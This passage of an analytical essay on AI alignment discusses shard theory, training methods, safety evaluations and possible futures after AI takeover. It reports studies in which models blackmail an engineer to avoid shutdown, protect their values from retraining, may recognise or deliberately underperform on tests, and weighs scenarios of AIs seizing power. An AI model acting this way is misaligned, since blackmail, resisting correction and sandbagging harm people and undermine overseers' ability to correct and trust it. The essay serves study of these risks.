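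There is less evidence on how models treat changes to their own values. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to give lower ratings the more the reversal went against their current preferences. The researchers say these answers to hypothetical questions don't show models actively resisting change. Other researchers have found that a model may act to protect its existing values from retraining. This would help people if the values were good, but it would also get in the way of anyone trying to correct a mistake.

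What a model protects may depend on what it thinks it is. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on different descriptions of themselves. Compared with the original models, some of the fine-tuned models were more likely to reject changes to whatever they now identified with and to approve of copying themselves. These choices were also hypothetical.

In the experiment closest to Turner's story, Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts (the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation). Each model started with an empty prompt and had tools to draft, test and adopt new versions. Across 54 runs, some models had no assigned goal, while others had to make themselves happier or better. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through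 repeated revision, even in a GPT-4o run that lasted 101 rounds. The models differed much more in whether they stopped, with both Claude models declaring themselves finished in every run and GPT-4o in only 11%.

None of the models wrote a prompt that would make it a single-minded maximiser of the kind that critics of shard theory fear. But each model's weights stayed the same throughout, so it could keep writing the same values back into its prompts. A model that can change its weights would not have that fixed source of values. Stroganov also analysed the content of the prompts, not whether the models acted on it.

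## Whether training can be designed and tested so that values hold

Developers can't follow a system through every later round of learning and reflection, so they influence it mostly beforehand, by choosing what to train it on and how to test it. Pope hopes developers can learn by trial and error how training affects later behaviour. He argued on AXRP that they would then need neither a reward that captures everything people mean by "good" nor an evaluator that is always right. They could choose the kind of training that turns out well, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

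Part of his evidence is that image classifiers with different designs, trained on different data, learned to recognise images in much the same order. This suggests that lessons from one model should apply to models with other architectures. Chan's example of identical training runs that ended in different internal solutions is evidence against this. Neither result measures whether networks behave alike on inputs unlike their training data, which matters most here. Two networks can learn the same pictures in the same order and still give different labels to a picture unlike any of them.

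Pope also tried to talk OpenAI's models into pressing a button that would make them hate humans. He argued that pressing it was a good idea because a model that hated humans would be glad to have done so. The earliest model agreed when he framed it positively. A later one refused because the button could have other drawbacks, but it allowed that hating humans might be good. GPT-4 refused and spotted the fallacy. Pope saw steady progress across the models. But a developer who checked only for refusals would have passed the model that allowed that hating humans might be good.

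He doesn't think shard theory itself guarantees anything. Some people are evil, so a theory that ruled out evil learners would be wrong about humans. He thinks the theory shows only that this kind of training can produce real values, and the rest of his optimism comes from how neural networks learn.

### Whether honesty is the simpler rule

Pope's claim that honesty is simpler than selective lying rests on the tendency of neural networks to learn low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. The rule "always be honest" produces the same behaviour however likely the listener is to notice a lie. A network following "be honest unless nobody will notice" has to estimate that likelihood, which can jump because of a tiny detail, such as whether the user has opened a log file, so it would have to behave in opposite ways in two nearly identical conversations. If both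 rules fit the training data equally well, the network should learn to always be honest.

He thinks the same tendency makes the wish to stay good easy to learn, no matter how complicated it is to work out what is good in a particular case.

Daniel Filan pointed out that "always say the same thing" is even simpler. Pope agreed, but said networks don't learn it because the training data rules it out. The data may rule out honesty too. Filan argued that honesty can even look more complicated than doing whatever people rate highly, because an honest model has to notice when raters are wrong and give an answer they will mark down. Pope reasonably asked why training would ever produce such honesty, since it doesn't fit the data, but his question supports Filan's side.

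Suppose raters judge 10,000 answers and prefer a flattering falsehood to the honest answer in 200 of them. A model that says whatever raters like would score better on those 200 than one that is always honest. Which model training produces depends on the pattern of the raters' mistakes. If the mistakes are scattered at random, a rule that reproduces them has to switch its answer at 200 unrelated points, so training's bias toward slowly varying functions favors honesty. If raters make the same mistake every time, such as rewarding praise of their own writing, the exception is easy to learn. Pope's argument is therefore stronger against a model that calculates when it can get away with lying than against one that flatters.

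Good values may also lower a model's reward in situations that trainers know well, as with the empathetic model that wondered whether its calculus problems were worth doing. Similarly, a model might score lower for telling a rater something unwelcome, and training would then select a slightly different motive from the start. The problem should get worse as training moves to long, open-ended tasks, because it is harder for engineers to guess how a model would act on each possible motive.

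Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They had the company's reward model select examples of an AI behaving well when it works alone. These examples improved a Claude model's behaviour less than examples that another language model had only checked for misconduct. They believe the reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such settings.

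### Forks with too many tines

One obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, explains how this might work with an example from its author's years in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of the brain. The laboratory taught a network to recognise objects such as forks, and the essay compares the training data to an island:

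- A new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is near the shore. Most tests of AI behaviour are like this.
- A four-tined fork is in a lake if the training forks had three or five tines. There is familiar ground all round it, and a network that has learned what makes something a fork should recognise it.
- A fork with two or six tines is in a bay if the training forks had three to five. It is familiar in every way but one, and the network may well get it wrong.
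- A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table with a light behind it, is far out to sea.

The essay treats a chatbot that ends up running the world as a case far from its training. To narrow that gap, it proposes adding training scenarios about the decisions that matter most. In one, a user argues persuasively that the AI must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the AI realises that it could steer people towards a world that nearly all of them would prefer. These scenarios could be a small part of training, so they need not cost much.

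It also helps to vary details that shouldn't matter. The essay cites a 2016 project that trained a drone's controller entirely in simulation, with constantly changing wall textures, lighting and furniture, and then flew the drone in real buildings. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect with language models when they added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary chat training, though no task needed the tools. This produced a small but significant improvement in the model's behavior when it had to act alone.

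Broader training also forces developers to decide what they want, because they can't write a training example without knowing what answer it should teach. Someone has to say whether an object with six tines is a fork before a network can learn it. The essay gives the example of an AI that notices that humans are only a small share of the beings it could help. Copied minds would raise a similar question.

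No training set can contain options that nobody has thought of, or situations that the system's own inventions will create. Any chance to seize power that developers present in training is fictional, and a system that can tell fictional chances from real ones might learn to refuse only the fictional ones.

The essay also warns that training a system to reach certain conclusions about its goals may amount to lying to it. Suppose developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason well, and then, at the last minute, to say that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A strong reasoner might conclude that this description of itself was false. But if the rest of its training gives it no strong reason to favour another goal, the same last-minute training could lead it to adopt goals that favour people.

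### Teaching reasons as well as examples

If no training set can cover every situation, developers might do better to teach why some conduct is right and let the system work out what to do in situations it wasn't trained on. Two groups of researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2026. Both used scenarios in which an AI can do something unethical to protect itself or its goal. In a typical scenario, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Some models blackmail the engineer.

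Kutasov and colleagues trace the problem in Claude's case to a gap in its training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, and when a model had to act alone, it seems to have fallen back on what it had read about AIs, including science fiction. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Pope and Turner might say the name was part of the context that activated its good values.

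The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it took the unethical option, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| What the extra training showed | Amount of text (tokens) | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resisting them and discussing its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
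| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of correct behaviour, in situations very like the tests, made surprisingly little difference until the examples included reasons. To get the reasons, the researchers had a model write the examples under an instruction to oppose deception and be open about its doubts. They deleted that instruction before training. The advice in the last row came from ordinary conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Training on it worked as well as training on the best of the other data, with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

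These results don't cleanly separate the effect of reasons from the effect of quality. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%, so ethical advice achieved little by itself, and the benefit depended on how good the advice was.

When developers train a model on situations that resemble their tests, good results on those tests can hide misbehavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had the training.

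In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, few of which had anything to do with blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. That is encouraging, but this reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, unlike the kind that made o3 more attentive to graders. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

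Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied more directly how reasons affect what a model learns from examples. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained an assistant's preference for some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a belief in affordable goods. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed these preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

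The cheese conversations were ambiguous in the same way as CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the far right. Nobody chose how the CoinRun agent would resolve that ambiguity, but the researchers resolved it in advance for the cheese conversations, without having to foresee every case in which affordability would matter.

They then tried the method on the email scenarios. The models first trained on documents about why an AI shouldn't cling to its own survival, some of which drew on Buddhist ideas of impermanence, and then only on simple conversations. The rate of unethical actions fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of those conversations, however, this training caught up in the second model, and the rates approached zero with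 both methods. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of conversations needed, at least on tests this easy.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a document containing five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules to match the second's length. Explanations and extra rules both reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule into an excuse for harm. In one model, the rate of such misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. The finding is relevant to Ruthenis's worry that a system will keep a value in name while reinterpreting it, because a model that knows what a rule is for has less room to reinterpret it.

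All of this supports teaching reasons, but the evidence comes from one company and from scenarios where the right answer is obvious to people, such as that blackmail is wrong. Explanations may not settle less obvious cases. An explanation of consent that covers every case its writers can think of may still leave open whether consent to an irresistible message counts.

### The first time failure would be catastrophic

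Developers usually learn from failures, but some AI failures would leave nobody able to correct them. Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real option to go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power, and safe if it doesn't. Developers have to train and test the AI mostly on safe inputs, and it then has to behave well on dangerous ones the first time.

An AI that behaves well in training might stop doing so later for two reasons. It might have been behaving well to mislead its developers, or its motives might have been sincere but failed to carry over to new situations. Carlsmith worries a great deal about deception, but treats the second problem as a separate scientific one that researchers can study now by training an AI on one range of situations and testing it on another.

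In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods produce a tangle of alien drives that resemble good values only in training. Carlsmith thinks the alien drives are plausible, and he accepts that an AI which reshaped the world to suit even slightly wrong values could leave it worthless to people. But he thinks developers only need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, and that its motives can be much less human than those of an AI they would trust to run the universe.

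His example is an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. This AI is dangerous only if it actually meets cases where the two differ, and the difference leads it to seize power. Two honest people may also disagree about odd hypothetical cases, and we can still trust both with money.

The argument depends on how the AI uses its concept. An image classifier with a slightly inhuman idea of a cat can sort new photographs well enough, but the image it would score highest out of all possible images might look nothing like a cat. A refusal to lie works more like sorting. The AI checks whether an action would be a lie and, if so, rejects it. It isn't searching for the most honest possible world, so the errors in an imperfect concept that such a search would exploit should matter less.

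This helps shards that bid against certain kinds of action. But developers also want AIs to pursue long-term aims when told to, such as making money over ten years. Carlsmith accepts that such an aim puts pressure on every restraint. An AI that won't lie may find a way to gain power without lying. Its aversion to lying may also be too weak when a lot is at stake, or so strong that the AI is too timid to be useful. Claude Mythos 5's harmful software package suggests that such restraints can already be too weak.

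Carlsmith also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much dangerous inputs have to differ from safe ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be in radically unfamiliar situations all the time, simply because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no way to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it any real power. The AI would have the same abilities before and after gaining that power, so the change in its inputs might be modest.

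For that to work, developers have to know which inputs are dangerous. In Anthropic's security exercises they didn't, because they thought the models had no internet access. The models first had a chance to harm real companies during a test that was supposed to be safe.

Even good tests can't rule out rare failures. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If copies of the system then had 100,000 real opportunities to go rogue, they might take about 100 of them. The calculation also assumes that the real opportunities resemble the tests.

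Carlsmith calls relying on alien motives in a superintelligence extremely scary and doesn't recommend it. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability, about as obedient as today's, can help researchers find a better method first. His argument is much more convincing for these intermediate AIs, because people can still restrict what they can do.

### What weaker systems reveal about stronger ones

Pope's method and Carlsmith's plan both assume that we can learn about future AI systems by experimenting on current ones. In an exchange with Turner when GPT-4 was the leading model, Ruthenis argued that we can learn almost nothing this way. He said the systems of the time weren't generally intelligent, so studying their internals couldn't show whether general intelligence brings deception and ruthless planning with it, as it sometimes does in humans. He thought the two sides would have about equally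 good evidence until researchers had studied a generally intelligent AI or had a formal theory of one. He concluded that developers shouldn't build larger systems until they could prove them safe.

Turner replied that people also mostly care about others and haven't destroyed the world, so the human example can support either side. A comparison is useful only if the same mechanism operates in both cases. An analogue computer can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both, and Turner thought a shared learning process linked brains and artificial networks in a similar way. He put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5 to 15%, but he expected dangerous planning to come mainly from software that people build around models, and companies to deal with problems as they appeared.

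Ruthenis's claim is harder to defend now that models solve open mathematical problems and work alone for a day or more, because experiments now test systems much closer to the ones he feared. Turner's forecast has held up only in part. The written reasoning of o3 and Mythos 5 did reveal a good deal, but developers now train the models themselves to act alone. Neither argument shows that a trend will continue past the next increase in ability.

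Carlsmith adds that pessimists can't count every incident of bad behaviour as evidence while ignoring the times models behave well in new situations. That is right in principle, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release.

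Anthropic has to draw conclusions from such evidence when it decides what to release. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The report gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training processes, the particular training these models received, and the results of alignment tests. It rates each as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

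It is reasonable to draw a strong conclusion from several moderate grounds if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose there are four, and each would miss a badly misaligned model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four would miss it 0.2<sup>4</sup> = 0.16% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance of some change that defeats all four at once, the total is over 5%, about thirty times as high. One such change could be a sudden shift in models' abilities and inclinations with scale, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

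Another limitation on the list is that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects. Shard theory gives a reason to take this seriously, because if a model's values depend on context, the tests can all be accurate and still miss a context in which the model is misaligned.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or cut their review, though it made no cuts. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the current risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. But they judged that the evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't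 confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They thought the risk was low partly because of safeguards and alignment training, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that reason weakens as models become more capable.

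## What kind of world would result

Suppose a future AI system, or group of systems, becomes so capable that nobody can overrule it. By then, its human-aligned shards might be intact, active only around people, distorted, or a small part of a larger mixture.

### If the values hold

A system that still cared about people would have to decide whose interests to serve. Its shards would have formed from rewards that one company, under one government, gave it for pleasing particular customers. It might serve the company, the government and those customers faithfully while harming everyone else. The philosopher William MacAskill, who works at the research organisation Forethought, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that several are unlikely to do so together. He also thinks an AI would be less likely to be loyal to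 one head of state if several countries wrote its constitution together.

The system would also need to know which version of people's wishes to serve. If it serves what they want now, it will help with the virus research that Byrnes considers reckless, because the scientists, funders and governments involved all want it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* explains that this is awkward for optimists like Millidge and Pope, because their case rests on an AI being guided by what people want and so gives no reason to trust an AI that argues people out of what they want. An AI persuasive enough to end the virus research could also persuade people of things that are false.

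Perhaps the system should serve what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky calls this coherent extrapolated volition, and Conitzer's imaginary council tried something like it for ants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that people's extrapolated wishes would agree. People agree now partly because health, money and freedom help with almost any goal, and partly because few have thought hard about what they ultimately want. Further reflection could separate their views, just as two people who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Many people would also reject the advice of their wiser selves. The essay compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

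A less extreme system could still improve on obedience, for example by telling a government how likely a laboratory leak is and letting it reconsider. This would correct ordinary mistakes while leaving people in charge of their values, though it wouldn't help when people understand the facts and still want something terrible.

Byrnes's alternative is to trust a process of moral growth without knowing where it leads. Developers would give an AI human-like social drives and then accept whatever it came to want as good, much as people entrust the future to their children. Byrnes doesn't think current training produces such an AI, but he thinks developers could try to build one.

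Byrnes argues that individuals often turn down easy pleasures, but that over the generations technology has satisfied inborn drives more and more directly, for example with television and fentanyl. Social instincts have been an exception because, until recently, only other people could satisfy them. He worries that charming artificial companions will change this, and that an AI with human-like social instincts could drift the same way, coming to prefer artificial people who are easier to please than real ones.

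The comparison with children is also incomplete, because each human generation overlaps with the last, inherits much the same drives, and has never had the power to decide the future for everyone who comes after it. An AI with decisive influence might have that power. If developers let it gain influence slowly, so that people could still intervene, they would keep more of what makes succession between human generations tolerable, but they would also be relying less on the AI's shards to keep it aligned.

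### If they hold only near people

A system might care about the people it talks to and plan without much regard for anyone else. At first this could look like success, because anyone who spoke to the system would get patience and real help. But it would close hospitals and choose sites for power stations according to its other values, then comfort the people harmed. If enough of them told it about their losses, it might reverse some decisions, as a minister sometimes does after meeting a victim.

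That remedy depends on people being able to complain. Forethought points out that much past moral progress came from groups that protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do this. Developers could design digital minds that never complain, and people who don't yet exist can't object to anything. A shard that activates only when someone in front of it is unhappy wouldn't respond to any of them, however many there were.

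Reflection could make this arrangement unstable, because the system might resolve the inconsistency by caring about nobody. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares imagines an AI that is kind when it reasons about particular people but ruthless when it thinks abstractly about strategy. The AI concludes that the strategy is right, removes its kindness, and uses other tools that win people's cooperation equally well.

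Someone who only talked to such a system might not notice the change. It would remain pleasant while it needed cooperation, which might not be long if it had decisive influence.

### If they hold in distorted form

Yudkowsky and Soares give an extreme example of distortion in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. In their example, a superintelligence has every human value except a taste for novelty, so it finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. They don't expect this to happen, because developers who could get everything else right would almost surely not launch the AI before finishing.

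They think a mix of roughly human-like drives is more plausible. An AI might have something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature, which people might find reassuring. But even keen conservationists would probably rid nature of agonising parasites if they could. An AI might similarly preserve humanity but remove whatever it found unpleasant about us. The resulting people could be numerous, healthy and content, yet unlike anything people alive today would have chosen to become.

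Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile underlies these examples. He argues that human values have several parts, and that losing just one of certain parts would leave the future almost worthless. Without boredom, people might relive one perfect experience for ever. If contact with reality didn't matter, they might spend their lives in machines that simulate success. If consciousness didn't matter, the future might contain flourishing societies in which nobody felt anything. The argument usually relies on extreme optimisation.

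Carlsmith examines this claim in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), citing Katja Grace's observation that these are very particular ways for values to differ slightly. Many other differences would do little harm, such as whether someone loves pink diamonds or white ones. Value may therefore be fragile in only some respects, and nobody has a list of them.

Carlsmith's main point is that the argument applies to human successors too, since nothing in it is specific to machines. Some of his friends would accept a life in a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard a future they controlled might be worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians, who want above all to prevent suffering, might prefer an empty universe. The two have similar brains, styles of thought and favourite blogs, but they would build opposite worlds with unlimited power. Soares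 worries that an AI's final values will depend on how it resolves its inner conflicts, but Carlsmith replies that the same is true of people.

Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. He doesn't believe that any small difference in values ruins the future. He points out that this reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that you can't trust anyone else, or even yourself once a book or a love affair has changed you.

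Readers can use this to test their own view of fragility. If you think a decent stranger with absolute power would, after long reflection, make a fairly good world, then small differences in values aren't always fatal, and an AI that differed from you only as much as the stranger does might also do fairly well. How much trained AIs differ from people is a separate question. If you think no stranger could be trusted with that power, then much of the danger comes from giving anyone absolute power, and better training won't remove that danger.

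An AI could aim at whatever people are trying to achieve, or would be trying to achieve if they were wiser, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that developers must list every human value and give each the right weight. Their supplement says humanity could one day solve the problem of giving an AI this aim, but calls doing so with present methods a pipe dream. They consider it even more important that an AI let people correct it, because then a distortion needn't be permanent.

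### If they survive as a small part of a mixture

In Turner's diamond story, a weak shard for human approval lasts through the values handshake, but everyone still dies. Some researchers think an AI that cared even a little about people could save them, because doing so would take so little of its resources.

The usual illustration is sunlight. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth habitable, it would have to leave a gap. Earth has a radius *r* of about 6.37 million metres and is about 150 billion metres (*d*) from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's output that it intercepts is

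π*r*<sup>2</sup> / 4π*d*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. People's bodies need far less than this. At 100 watts each, eight billion people run on 800 billion watts, although growing their food takes much more energy than the food contains. The table shows what various shares of the Sun's output would provide.

| Share of the Sun's output | Compared with the sunlight Earth receives | Compared with the power of all human bodies |
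|---|---|---|
| One millionth | About 2,200 times as much | About 480 million times as much |
| One billionth | About twice as much | About 480,000 times as much |
| One trillionth | About 1/450 | About 480 times as much |

Whether a system would give up such a share depends on what it wants. Suppose it scores each outcome as

(1 − *w*) × *s* + *w* × *h*

where *s* is the share of sunlight left for its other aims, *h* is 1 if humanity lives on and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the weight of care. The system spares Earth whenever *w* is greater than about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. When care and expansion divided 100 units of resources, care could end up with nothing, because both shards wanted resources without limit. Here care wants one cheap thing, so a tiny weight is enough.

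Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the best-known case that AIs would have at least this much kindness, meaning a willingness to help weak creatures get what they themselves want. In a debate with Soares, he argued that people would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to such help. Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, so it would be strange to be sure that AIs will be a million times less kind. He also noted that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind, and that training puts almost no pressure on a preference that uses a trillionth of a system's resources. Developers also train AIs to imitate kind people and reward them for treating users well, whereas kindness was never a goal of evolution.

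Christiano thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. A system that cared a little about people might still kill them in a war for control, fail to restrain other systems, or find that sparing everyone meant giving up more than it had seemed. Even a tiny risk could make the sacrifice much larger. If leaving people free created a one-in-a-million risk that they would build a successful rival, the system's expected loss would be over 2,000 times what it would lose by leaving them the sunlight, and under the formula *w* would have to exceed a millionth for it to spare them.

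Yudkowsky's 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, is often read as a reply to this kind of hope. He points out that Bernard Arnault, a businessman with about $170 billion, won't give you $77, although that is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light. A superintelligence would likewise need a reason to leave Earth its sunlight, even if it lost very little by doing so. People couldn't count on trading their labour for the sunlight either. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, but a superintelligence might get more from the sunlight than people could produce with it, just as a horse's work was sometimes worth less than its hay after cars arrived.

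The essay also explains why an AI would take all the sunlight. Companies keep training AIs to solve harder problems, which favours AIs that don't stop trying. Even if an AI has a hundred drives, one that can always use a little more energy is enough to make it enclose the Sun.

But Yudkowsky was answering people who said that humanity would be safe simply because the solar system is large. He accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily spare the resources, and remarks that the size of the solar system would then hardly matter. He therefore gives a good reply to the argument from size but doesn't address Christiano's argument that the AI would care.

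Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a mind can form them in other ways, such as through a reputation for honesty. Human kindness also includes many details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating provoke anger, and different details might produce something that people wouldn't recognise as kind. Empathy may depend on a quirk of the brain, since people seem to imagine others' feelings with the same machinery that produces their own. Another person's pain therefore hurts them too, but an AI may have no such overlap.

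Christiano thought that such lists of causes support his side. If ten separate features each made people a bit kinder, other minds would probably have some features of their own that made them kinder, whereas humans might well be a rare exception if kindness had come from one extraordinary accident. I find this a persuasive reason not to be nearly certain that AIs will be indifferent, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely kindness is.

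There is also disagreement about what exactly the AI would care about. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wishes for the end of humanity, or hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They don't present these scenarios as predictions.

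The formula shows why a small weight doesn't protect against this. Suppose the care shard gives *h* a value of 0.9 for people as they are and 1 for people redesigned to be more agreeable, and that both options take the same resources. The system will redesign them whether *w* is a half or a billionth, because *w* multiplies both values. A low weight affects how many resources the system devotes to people, but not how accurate its idea of a good life for them is.

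Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes asking the creatures you want to help, and trying something else if they hate what you are doing. He argued that this is enough to rule out help that they would consider as bad as death. Soares replied that people might agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset. But the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting that an indifferent-seeming AI might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

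Language models strengthen Christiano's answer because they have learned from human writing that helping usually involves asking. They don't remove Soares's worry, since a sufficiently persuasive system can get people to agree to almost anything. Slight care therefore gives people a better chance of surviving than of choosing how they live. Soares's comparison with horses in *But why would the AI kill us* fits this outcome. Horses are still around after losing their economic use because some people enjoy having them. They have no say in how many there are or what people breed them for.

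### How much of the possible good is at stake

Humanity could also survive and live well, but still miss most of what it might have achieved. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) try to measure how much value a nearly right future would lose. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A "mostly great" future is worth more than 0.5, so it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

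Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a mostly great future, by this definition, is probably not easy to reach, though they agree that the opposite intuition is strong. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, nature recovers, science advances, and bargaining has replaced war. Few people would risk a world like that on a coin toss.

They argue that one mistake could eliminate most of the future's value, and that the people living with it might not notice. Society might treat conscious digital minds as property. It might fill the universe with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, even if those matter, or use vast resources to preserve friendship and knowledge, even if only bliss matters. Such disagreements make little practical difference now, but a superintelligence could devote so many resources to one view that almost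 none remained for the others.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors. With five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth only about 0.03, and even one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. The table compares this product with a simple average of the factors.

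| Five factors | Value if factors multiply | Value if factors average |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Four at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The conclusion depends heavily on multiplying the factors. Multiplying seems right for consciousness if only experiences matter, because a world without experience would then be worth nothing, however good it was in other respects. It seems less natural for diversity, because a world of happy people with similar tastes would lose some of its value but not nearly all of it. A world shaped by nearly right values could therefore contain most of the possible good or very little, depending on which factor was wrong.

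On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well. A wonderful society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would then achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine views on which value has an upper limit, and find that most of these are hard to satisfy too, sometimes because even a tiny proportion of suffering greatly reduces a world's value. Someone who thinks that a good world for everyone alive is close to the best possible will reject much of this reasoning, and for them an AI with nearly right values could do nearly everything that matters.

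Low scores can also mislead people about what a future would be like. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future worth a tiny fraction of the best as barren. The present world without any of its pain might score very little on this scale, yet most people would be overjoyed to live in it. The scale measures what a civilisation could have added, so it is more useful for deciding what to aim for than for describing what life would be like.

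MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he now puts it at 5 to 10%, mainly because people with different values may be able to trade.

### One system, many systems, or nobody in charge

If a single system gains control, its values may become locked in, so that nobody can change them later. Any distortion in those values would then be permanent, including any that developed after the system took control. If the values were good, the system could prevent wars and stop anyone from building something worse. Even so, lock-in would end the moral progress that comes from people arguing with those in power, unless the system's values included a willingness to listen.

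In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought doubts that a dictator with superintelligent advisers would eventually work out what is good and want to bring it about. Some readers of the draft had thought so, and concluded that even a dictator might do well. But if there are objective moral facts, they may be so strange that a ruler who learned them wouldn't care to follow them. If there are none, rulers who start with different values have no reason to arrive at the same ones. Advisers don't solve the problem, since politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook.

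If there are many systems, the right values don't have to win everywhere. If most systems want something like the common-sense utopia and a few want as much happiness as possible across the universe, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligence could help by making contracts that nobody can break. A human-aligned system with a small share of power might then secure Earth for people while the others give up little. This is Christiano's hope applied to a separate system instead of a shard.

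Bargaining works badly between systems that both want unlimited resources for slightly different purposes. For example, two systems that each want to fill the universe with a different kind of happiness have little to offer each other. The result also depends on how much power each side starts with and what happens if they fail to agree, so a human-aligned system that arrived late or with little power might get very little.

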